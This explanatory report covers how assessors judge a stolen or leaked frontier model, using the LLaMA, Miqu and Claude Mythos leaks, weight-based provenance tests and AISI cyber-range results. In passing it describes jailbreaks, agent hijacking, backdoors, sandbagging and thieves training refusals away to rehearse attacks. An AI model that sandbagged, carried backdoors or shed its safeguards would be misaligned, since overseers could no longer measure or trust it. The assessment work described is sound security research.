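# Assessing a stolen or leaked frontier AI model: capabilities, vulnerabilities and misuse risk

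## What a stolen model contains and what an assessor needs to know

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Most people use such a model through a website or app, while the model itself runs on the developer's computers. It is stored as a set of files, which anyone with access to them can copy. An intruder may download them over a network, an employee may carry them out, or a researcher with permission to use them may pass them on. The developer cannot recall a copy. An assessor then has to work out what the copy can do, where it is weak and how much harm it makes possible, often with little documentation.

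In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the files to researchers whom it approved case by case. In early March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. LLaMA was the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak, and it requested the takedown of at least one posted copy. Takedowns do not remove copies already on private machines.

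### What the files hold

The most valuable files contain the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The largest LLaMA model has about 65 billion of them. In a report on protecting weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) explained that a thief would want them most because they are the product of all the expensive parts of training, including the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing time. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the architecture, which is the layout into which the numbers fit, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

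A short configuration file usually records the architecture. The largest LLaMA model, for example, has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads, and works on lists of 8,192 numbers. If the file is missing, an assessor may still recover much of this information, because the number and size of the weight arrays reflect the number of layers and their width. RAND makes the same point in general terms. Some settings are harder to infer from the arrays, and a wrong guess about them can make a good model produce nonsense.

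The tokeniser, another small file, cuts text into tokens and gives each a number. LLaMA's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits and characters it does not recognise into bytes. An assessor who uses the wrong tokeniser gives the model garbled input, and may then mistake this set-up error for a weakness in the model.

Two other things worth stealing, the scaffold and internal documents, are often stored elsewhere on a company's network, so an intruder can reach either without touching the weights. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and it is part of the developer's source code. Internal documents include test results, drafts and staff discussions. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during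 a security test in September 2026. The following month, thezvi's *AI #192* described how testers had got into Anthropic's workplace chat through flaws in other firms' software. A leak can therefore include documents without the model, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, or a model without documents, as with Miqu in 2024.

### What stays behind

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the trained network, and the system is what a developer builds by adding an interface, data pipelines and safety filters to it. Someone who steals the weights gets the model but not most of the system built around it.

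A thief does not get a model's system-level safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and account controls that the developer runs around it. A stolen copy does keep the model-level safeguards, which are the refusals and other restraints trained into the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train them away. A developer's published refusal rate for dangerous requests may therefore not hold for the copy, particularly if the developer measured it with the filters on. The copy may also be less capable than the product at first, because the thief has to rebuild whatever search tools and scaffold the developer had built around the model.

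A stolen model also usually comes without its training data, which are bulky. RAND notes that developers often scrape these data from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers, so they are less secret than the weights. A thief can run the model without them, but an assessor who cannot search them cannot easily tell whether a high test score reflects skill or memory of the test questions.

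A thief also leaves behind what the staff know, such as which prompts get the best results from the model, which failures come from a bug in the tools, and what an early version did that the final one does not. Staff can take some of this knowledge with them, though. RAND observes that an engineer could memorize the architecture.

### Capability and vulnerability

A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions, such as a given set of tools, a number of attempts and a level of human help. The claim that a model can find flaws in software means little unless the assessor knows whether it had a debugger and whether an expert was guiding it. What a model does for ordinary customers is a poor guide to its capabilities, because customers don't push it very hard and its safeguards are on.

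"Vulnerability" causes more confusion, since people use the word for three different things.

Some vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the model itself that an attacker can exploit. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act for the attacker. The people at risk are those who rely on the model. A thief who wants forbidden answers has little use for a jailbreak, since he can retrain the weights. But he can use his copy to practice attacks in private, then try them on the version the developer still offers to customers.

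Other vulnerabilities are planted deliberately. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Backdoors threaten whoever adopts the model, and a test that doesn't include the trigger won't reveal them. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights the developer publishes), the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Since 2025, the mandate of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, has included searching for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems.

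A model can also help an attacker exploit weaknesses in the world, such as an unpatched server or a gap in a laboratory's screening of orders. These weaknesses lie outside the model, but they belong in the assessment because the model's capability may make them easier to exploit. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with other available tools. A model that is easy to jailbreak can be of no help to a criminal, while one that resists every known jailbreak may be dangerous once a thief has trained the refusals away. Reporting only that a model "is vulnerable" therefore doesn't give readers the information they need to act.

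### Reading about a model and running it

An assessor has two ways to learn about these things. Documentary review means judging a model from what people have written about it, such as model cards (the developer's summary of a model and its limits), technical reports and internal files. Direct testing means running the model on tasks, or examining its weights and internal activity.

Documentary review works close to its best for the LLaMA models, because the documents were public before the leak. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the architecture, the tokeniser, the training settings and results on 20 benchmarks. It also lists the sources of the training data: 67% from one large crawl of the web, 15% from a second web collection, 4.5% each from the code site GitHub, Wikipedia and books, and the rest from scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Some of this also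 helps an assessor interpret test results. The largest LLaMA model scored a few points below two rivals on a broad exam of academic knowledge, and Touvron and colleagues suggested this was because they had trained it on only 177 gigabytes of books and papers, while the rivals had used up to two terabytes. An assessor with only the weights could measure this gap but would have to guess the reason for it.

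Even so, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote after the leak that such models have "broadly unknown capabilities", in a passage CyberScoop quoted. He had a point, because Touvron and colleagues had tested common sense, reading, mathematics, programming, bias and toxicity, but not whether the models could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers write documents for their own purposes, so an assessor won't find answers in them to questions that nobody asked before publication.

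Direct testing can help show what an attacker could do with the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large developers in that industry body, sorts these tests into three types. A relative capability assessment compares the model's benchmark scores with those of a familiar model. It is quick, but benchmark scores are only loosely related to real harm. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think an attacker needs in order to succeed, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. A threat simulation runs a long stretch of an attack under safe conditions, for instance by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, and comparing how far they get. It comes closest to showing what a real attacker could do, but is by far the most expensive.

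The Forum describes two ways that comparison with a known model can reassure a developer, but only the first is useful for a stolen model. The first is to show that the new model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards. The second is to show that it is about as strong as one that is safe because of its safeguards, provided that the developer protects both in the same way.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

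If a model completes a task in a fair test, it can do the task. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, misread a clumsy prompt, lacked a tool it needed, or sandbagged, which means performing below its true ability. A failure shows only that the assessor's methods did not produce the behaviour. Test results are therefore lower bounds on what a model can do, and raising that bound through prompts, tools or further training is called elicitation.

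The published LLaMA figures, all for the largest model with the same weights, give an idea of how much elicitation can matter.

| Test | Simple set-up | Score | More generous set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (NaturalQuestions) | No worked examples | 23.8% | 64 worked examples in the prompt | 39.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | One answer | 50.9% | Most common of 100 answers | 69.7% |
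| Short programs (HumanEval) | One attempt | 23.7% | At least one success in 100 attempts | 79.3% |

Generating a hundred attempts, as in the programming result, is useful only to someone who can recognise the right one. That is often easy for code, which can be run, but it may be slow and expensive for a laboratory procedure.

Small tests can also miss rare successes. Suppose a model completes a task in 1 run out of 100 on average. An assessor who makes 100 independent runs has a 37% chance of seeing no success (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), while a thief who makes 1,000 runs is almost certain to see one. As a rule of thumb, an assessor who sees no successes in *n* independent runs can rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly 3/*n*. This limit accounts for chance but not for a poor prompt, which would affect every run.

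The bound can also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with tools released later, and suggests treating results as valid for a limited time. This matters more for a stolen model, because its developer cannot withdraw it when somebody finds a better technique.

Negative results are still useful. If skilled people make a serious effort and fail, that is decent evidence that a less skilled attacker would fail too, at least for now. The Forum advises matching the effort to what the relevant adversary could realistically do. Some developers keep versions of their models with reduced refusals for this testing, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for inability. High scores need checking as well, because a model that was trained on the questions can look more capable than it is. Held-out benchmarks are meant to prevent this by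 keeping the test questions private, so that no model can have been trained on them.

### Who is doing the assessing

How much of this work is possible depends on who holds the model. Three kinds of assessor come up in practice.

| Assessor | Documents | Access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that lost the model | Training records, internal test results, the staff themselves | The original weights and training data, but not the thief's altered copy |
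| A state that captured it | Public papers and whatever came with the files | The weights, and often large computing resources and private test sets |
| An outsider who finds it online | Public papers, if the outsider can tell which model it is | The weights, possibly in a reduced form, on modest hardware |

Hurel and colleagues rank an evaluator's access from black-box (one can only send queries and read answers) through grey-box (some view of the model's internal activity) to white-box, which includes the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. Grouping these makes sense for the invited evaluators they have in mind, but a theft can separate them. A state with captured weights can inspect every number in the model without knowing what data its developers trained it on.

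The developer starts with a large advantage and can test its original model as thoroughly as it likes. The main thing it can't learn this way is what further training or scaffold the thief or someone else has added to the copy. The developer also has a reputation to protect, so outsiders have some reason to want its reassurances confirmed. An outside assessor must first establish what the files are. This was easy after the LLaMA leak because there was a paper to check them against.

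### What has leaked so far

By 2024, RAND counted one definite leak, and possibly a second, of a model that was among the best of its day and whose files could not be recovered. The sources it cited concern LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers for about a week when the link appeared, and neither leak involved a break-in at a leading laboratory.

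As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that anyone has stolen the weights of a closed flagship, meaning a top model that its developer offers only as a service, but concern about such theft has grown. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, Alper described letters in which the US congressman Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on attempts to access their weights. Alper noted that few cases of such theft are known. OpenAI and Anthropic have, however, repeatedly reported extraction, in which Chinese firms train their own models on the answers of American ones. Extraction produces a different model with its own weights, so findings from testing it don't automatically apply to the original.

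The lack of a confirmed theft offers limited reassurance, since a victim may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. The Financial Times has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's security scale, though Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

The evidence on how to assess a stolen frontier model comes largely from substitutes. Open-weight models resemble stolen ones closely in that anyone can run and alter them outside the developer's system. However, their developers expected this and may have trained and documented them accordingly. Other evidence comes from experimental models in which researchers plant a defect or a hidden ability and ask others to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can measure how often assessors find it, which isn't possible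 with a real leak. It is much less certain that defects planted by researchers are as hard to find as those planted by an enemy or those nobody intended.

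## Miqu, 2024: a leaked model without documents

On about 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. The name suggested that the model had 70 billion weights (parameters), but nobody said who had trained the model.

Miqu came with only a few lines of text, whereas a full research paper on LLaMA had already been published when its files leaked. The uploader, miqudev, posted three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes in *miqu-1-70b*. All three were quantised, meaning that the weights were stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. The accompanying note, Hugging Face's *miqu 70b*, included a prompt format, a warning not to change the position settings, and a mention of a 32,000-token context. It did not identify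 the developer, parent model or training data, and it included no test results.

### How users identified it

Miqu used Mistral's prompt format, and its name looked like a contraction of "Mistral quantised". Many people then considered Mistral's Mixtral the best open model, but the company had a stronger one, Mistral Medium, which Willison, in *Mixtral of experts*, described as closed and available through the company's own service. Users began comparing Miqu's answers with Medium's. One of them, in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), found that the two models phrased their answers identically, even in Russian. He argued that a prankster might have taught a model some standard puzzles but was unlikely to have also tuned it to match Medium's Russian.

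Benchmark scores supported the same conclusion but were weaker evidence. A tester quoted by TechBriefly (2024) got 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, from a 4-bit copy. That put Miqu above Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4. Another tester, quoted by Second State, placed it just below Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and reported about 61% on HumanEval, a programming test. High scores narrow the list of possible makers, but unrelated models can easily have similar scores.

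Some guesses about Miqu were wrong. In a discussion on Hugging Face, users passed on one person's claim that it was a "frankenmerge", a model assembled from layers of existing ones. That person had earlier called it a mixture of experts, which has several alternative feed-forward networks in each layer and a router that chooses between them. Another user thought it was a small mixture of experts trained on Mistral Medium's answers. This was also wrong, but it was a reasonable objection to the argument from style, because a model trained on another's answers tends to sound like it.

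On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, to get started with a few customers. The company finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first language model. Users had therefore been right that the leaked model came from Mistral. But Mensch did not call it Mistral Medium, and the fact that he described it as old counts against the claim that it was the version then on sale. He also did not explain the watermark.

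Mistral apparently did not try to remove the files. Instead, Mensch commented that the uploader "might consider attribution", according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. When one user asked for the model's removal in the Hugging Face thread *Ethical issue(s)*, others promised to upload it again.

### Opening an unknown model file

An assessor should treat a file like this as possible malware, because files in some model formats can run code when loaded. PyTorch, the most common software for training models, traditionally saves them with Python's "pickle" method, which allows this. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. GGUF, the format of the Miqu files, also stores data rather than programs, but a malformed file could still exploit a bug in the software that reads it.

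Scripts that accompany a model are another risk. One user posted code on Hugging Face for running a converted copy of Miqu. The code switched on an option that lets a downloaded model's own Python scripts run, which models with the standard Llama design don't need. A cautious assessor leaves that option off, prefers safetensors, and does the first tests on an isolated machine with no network connection or passwords. None of this protects against a backdoor in the weights themselves, which can be present even when the file is safe to load.

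### What the weights show

The names and shapes of a Llama-type model's weight arrays, or tensors, are enough to reconstruct most of its design. Llama 2 70B, the parent of Miqu, has the same depth (80 layers) and width (8,192 numbers per token) as the largest LLaMA model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

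The attention part has four matrices. The query and output matrices are 8,192 by 8,192, while the key and value matrices are 8,192 by 1,024, because several query heads share each key and value head. The feed-forward part has three matrices, each connecting the 8,192 numbers to 28,672 hidden units. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, these sizes give the following count.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
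|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 + 2 × 8,192 × 1,024 | 150,994,944 |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 | 704,643,072 |
| Normalisation, one layer | 2 × 8,192 | 16,384 |
| All 80 layers | 80 × 855,654,400 | 68,452,352,000 |
| Token tables at input and output | 2 × 32,000 × 8,192 | 524,288,000 |
| Final normalisation | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| **Total** | | **68,976,648,192** |

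The total of about 69 billion parameters matches the size that Featherless' *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) lists for a converted copy of Miqu. The later Llama 3.1 70B has the same layer dimensions, according to the file data on Ollama, but its larger vocabulary of 128,256 tokens brings its total to about 70.6 billion. An assessor could tell the two designs apart from the shape of the token table alone.

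File sizes provide another check. Dividing the size of each of the three Miqu files in bits by 69 billion weights gives roughly 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight, consistent with their labels of 2, 4 and 5 bits after allowing for quantisation overhead. The tensor list could also have settled the argument about whether Miqu was a mixture of experts, because the list for such a model would include a router and several sets of feed-forward matrices in each layer.

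Some settings can't be determined from the shapes of the arrays. A key matrix 1,024 wide could hold 8 heads of 128 numbers or 16 heads of 64. The activation function, a simple formula that the model applies to its hidden units, has no weights in this design. The prompt template isn't in the arrays either, because it is a convention for formatting text. GGUF files have a header that contains many of these settings. The Llama 3.1 header on Ollama, for example, gives the number of heads and the position base. Users of Miqu therefore had less to guess than someone with only the arrays.

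Trial and error can recover some of what is missing. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant suggested trying each standard activation function and keeping the one with the best benchmark results. Another guessed that rebuilding a model from named tensors alone could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was. He added that getting Google's Gemma to run properly took real effort even with a paper and some faulty code. These are only guesses, but they suggest that Miqu was an easy case because its parent model was public and its design was standard.

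The position settings are an example for which measurements exist. Llama models encode a token's position in the text by rotating parts of its internal representation, and a number called the base controls how quickly the rotation proceeds. Llama 2 normally uses a base of 10,000. *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, a Hugging Face page by a user who requantised the model, records how perplexity changed when he changed the base. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens.

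| Position base | Miqu | CodeLlama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.34 | 6.57 |
| 50,000 | 4.88 | 6.82 |
| 100,000 | 4.78 | 7.11 |
| 500,000 | 4.66 | 8.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.65 | 9.79 |

Both models were 2-bit copies, and the test passages were 512 tokens long. Miqu did best with a base of 1,000,000, but the difference from 500,000 is too small to determine the exact value. The setting also mattered for identifying the model, because the only other Llama 2 models the user knew with a base of 1,000,000 were Meta's CodeLlama programming models. He ruled out CodeLlama 70B partly because Meta released it a few days after Miqu appeared, and partly because it was much worse at predicting ordinary text.

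The CodeLlama column shows that a model's documents can mislead an assessor. The stated base for that model was 1,000,000, but it worked best at 10,000, and using the stated value would have raised perplexity by nearly 50%.

### Why a model can look weaker than it is

A wrong position base raises perplexity, but a wrong prompt template is easier to miss because the model may still write fluent text. Developers train chat models on conversations in which fixed markers separate the user's words from the answer. Without those markers, a model may continue the question instead of answering it, or fail to stop, and an automatic grader will count the result as wrong. Miqu's uploader also warned that some programs add the opening marker automatically, so it appears twice if the user also types it.

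Heavy quantisation damages a model differently, because it replaces each weight with a coarser approximation. The same Hugging Face page gives scores for Miqu at several levels of precision.

| Copy | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | Academic knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit | 88.1% | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| 2-bit, as leaked | 86.5% | 56.2% | 47.0% |
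| Smallest, nominally 1-bit | 78.1% | 45.2% | 39.0% |

The academic test used only 313 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, so the gap between 2 and 3 bits on that test could be due to chance. The smallest copy is clearly worse on all three tests. An assessor who found only that copy would be measuring the effects of compression as much as the model itself, and someone with a better copy could get better performance than the assessor measured.

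The test method can matter more than the precision. Users in the Hugging Face discussion reported that a converted copy of Miqu scored above 70% on the same academic test, about 20 points higher than in the table. That copy came from the leaked 5-bit file, and converting it to 16-bit could not restore the detail that quantisation had removed. Going from 2 to 3 bits had added only about 3 points, so the rest of the gap probably came from differences in the prompts, questions or scoring.

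An assessor can check the set-up of a documented model by trying to reproduce the developer's published scores, but Miqu had none. According to a model card copied in Hugging Face's *miqu 1 70b sf GPTQ*, the person who converted Miqu noted that an earlier conversion by someone else had arranged some arrays wrongly, and he compared his own version's answers with those of the original file. The answers began with the same words and then diverged. This partial agreement is good evidence against a gross error in his conversion, but it can't show that the original file was set up well.

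### Testing where a model came from

Most people accepted Mensch's statement about Miqu's origin, but another developer might deny a leak or say nothing. A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents one that needs only the two models' weights. Its null hypothesis is that the models are independent, meaning that their training started from separately drawn random weights. Two models can therefore be independent even if they were trained on the same data, or if one was trained on the other's answers.

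The test uses the hidden units in the feed-forward layers. Their order is arbitrary, since swapping two units along with their connections does not change what the model computes. Unit 500 in one model should therefore resemble unit 500 in an independently trained model no more than it resembles any other unit there. But if someone trains an existing model further, each unit usually stays recognisable and keeps its place.

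Zhu and colleagues compare the weights of every unit in a layer of the first model with those of every unit in the same layer of the second. They then pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The test statistic is the rank correlation between each unit's position and its partner's:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within a pair. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, all the differences are zero and r is 1. For independent models, the pairing is a random shuffle and r is close to 0. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models are independent. Fisher's method, a standard formula, then combines the p-values from all the layers.

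Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the design of the 7-billion-parameter Llama, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Zhu and colleagues also compared Llama 2 70B with a converted copy of Miqu and got a p-value no greater than 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Two unrelated models of the same design gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. The leaker had released only quantised files, so the test had detected the relationship despite both quantisation and Mistral's retraining.

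This is strong independent support for part of Mensch's account. The test does not show who did the retraining, and it can't distinguish a parent model from a child or from a sibling with the same ancestor. The link to Mistral still depends on the prompt format, the style of the answers and Mensch's confirmation.

Further training weakens the signal surprisingly little. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 through training on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on, and its p-value was still too small to represent. False alarms don't seem to be a problem either. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same method but different random starts, the p-values for the feed-forward weights stayed between 0.64 and 0.82.

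The simple test fails if someone reorders the hidden units after training, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, based on the fact that two of the three feed-forward matrices must keep their units in the same order for the model to work. It pairs up the units of the two models once by their activity in one matrix and once by their activity in the other, then checks whether the pairings agree. The test also works across different model designs, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. Its result behaved like a p-value in experiments, but there is no proof that it is one.

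An assessor who can only send queries needs another method. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They conclude that one model derives from the other only if this rate is significantly higher than the rate for each of several unrelated control models. In trials covering more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test identified were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed.

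This is a more careful version of what users did when they compared Miqu's Russian with Medium's, because the controls show how much agreement to expect by chance. It has limits that the weight tests don't. Heavy further training can hide a relationship between models, and similar training data can make unrelated models look related. The largest models in the trials had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Miqu.

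Newer work tries to make these tests more useful when the assessor does not suspect a particular parent model. This is a common problem, since over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no listed parent, according to *modelDNA* (2026). The tool it describes compares a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model with a database of known models, and can return no verdict when the evidence is poor. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a list of possible relatives, built to include all the true ones among the candidates at a chosen level of confidence. If only outputs are available, the method in *TokenPrint* (2026) uses 250 short runs per model to suggest relationships for closer testing.

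*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a method that perfectly separated a model's fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from independent models and from imitations trained on its answers. Most of the evidence comes from small models, including GPT-2. Telling descendants from imitations would have helped the user who suspected that Miqu was an imitation of Medium, but comparing the two would have required Medium's weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found in its experiments that rival methods largely tracked how similar the training data were, so they could miss a real descendant after a change of subject matter.

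### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A public accusation in 2025 showed how much the choice of test matters. On 30 June, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The suspected method was upcycling, in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model to create the experts of a larger one and then continues training.

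In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler fingerprint than the pairing of hidden units. For each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices. This gave four curves showing how the spread of the weights changed with depth, which they rescaled and compared between models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

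The method had some support, since the curves stayed similar in several cases where developers had openly built one model from another, including an earlier Qwen model made by upcycling. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Huawei's published code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", in a statement quoted by Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using open-source code but said it had licensed and marked it properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

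The copyright notice fits either account, since a company can reuse another's code without its weights. The correlation is more interesting, but it doesn't show whether the models were trained independently. Two unrelated models may have curves that rise or fall together because their designs or training methods are alike, and a high correlation doesn't show how likely that is. The comparison covered only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, not far below the figure for Pangu.

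The argument is also partly circular. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times the additional training in the Llemma test. Yoon and colleagues cited Pangu as evidence that their fingerprint survives that much training, but that inference is valid only if Pangu descended from Qwen. Their paper gave good reason to investigate but did not establish copying, and Huawei's denial did not explain the similarity. The weights of both models are public, so outsiders could get better evidence by applying the second test from Zhu and colleagues, which can compare models of different designs layer by layer.

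## Claude Mythos, 2026: leaked documents without the model

Anyone who downloaded Miqu could run it, though few people knew what it was. Two years later, a leak at Anthropic let outsiders read about an unreleased model that they couldn't run.

On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public in its content management system, the software its staff use to publish web pages. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explained that every uploaded file was public unless someone marked it private, and that anyone who knew how to request a file could get it without logging in. Anthropic fixed the problem after Fortune contacted the company, and blamed "human error". Most of the files were leftover images, banners and logos, but they also included a draft blog post announcing a model called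 Claude Mythos.

Anthropic said the exposed material did not involve its AI systems or core infrastructure. Days later, it accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code (Fortune, 2026). Claude Code is a scaffold in which Anthropic's testers ran Mythos. Within a week, outsiders had a description of the model and some of its scaffold software, but no weights.

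### What Anthropic had written

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that the draft was formatted as a web page, with headings and a publication date. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) notes that a second version differed only in calling the model Capybara, though its subtitle still used Mythos.

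In both versions, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training a model larger and more capable than Opus, its top line. The model got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic called it "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of "an upcoming wave of models" that could exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond.

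Because of this risk, Anthropic planned to start with a small group of organisations, which could use the model to strengthen their own code, and to widen access gradually. It also called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. The passages that Fortune and The Decoder quoted contain no test scores or prices.

### How much a reader could believe in March

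The draft was easy to authenticate. The files came from Anthropic's own system, and a spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing a new model and called it "a step change". This established that the model existed, but it wasn't independent evidence of how good the model was, since the praise came from the same company. The second version of the draft added no evidence either, because it differed only in the name.

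The draft was also publicity, and a company has an obvious reason to overstate its product in a launch post. Even a warning about the product's dangers can advertise its power. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, later called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), though as a competitor he had his own reasons for saying so. A careful reader could give more weight to the parts that did little to sell the model, such as those about its high running cost.

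The comparison with Opus 4.6 was more credible than the one with all other models, because Anthropic could run both of its own models on the same tests and outsiders would later be able to repeat the comparison. Anthropic could not have tested its rivals' unreleased models.

Earlier in March, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later quoted this passage. A reader who remembered it would have seen that the important new claim was about exploitation and looked for evidence of that first.

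An outsider could therefore have been fairly confident that Anthropic had a model with better cyber skills than Opus 4.6, but would have had little basis for saying whether it could, for example, break through a company's network on its own.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built a cyber range called The Last Ones that addresses this question. It simulates a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones. The work includes exploring the network, stealing login details, moving between machines and taking programs apart to see how they work.

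In the original set-up, the model ran in a simple agent program that alternated between reasoning and running commands, and it had a standard set of security-testing tools. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the program condensed the earlier part.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the exercise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes what appears to be the same exercise, run by an unnamed outside tester, and estimates that it would take an expert "over 10 hours". Both figures can be true, but someone with only the card might think the exercise takes half as long as AISI estimates.

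The range is easier to attack than a well-run company network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced in April, could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended network.

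| Model | AISI's report | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. Later models, including the open-weight Kimi K3, have also been tested on the range.

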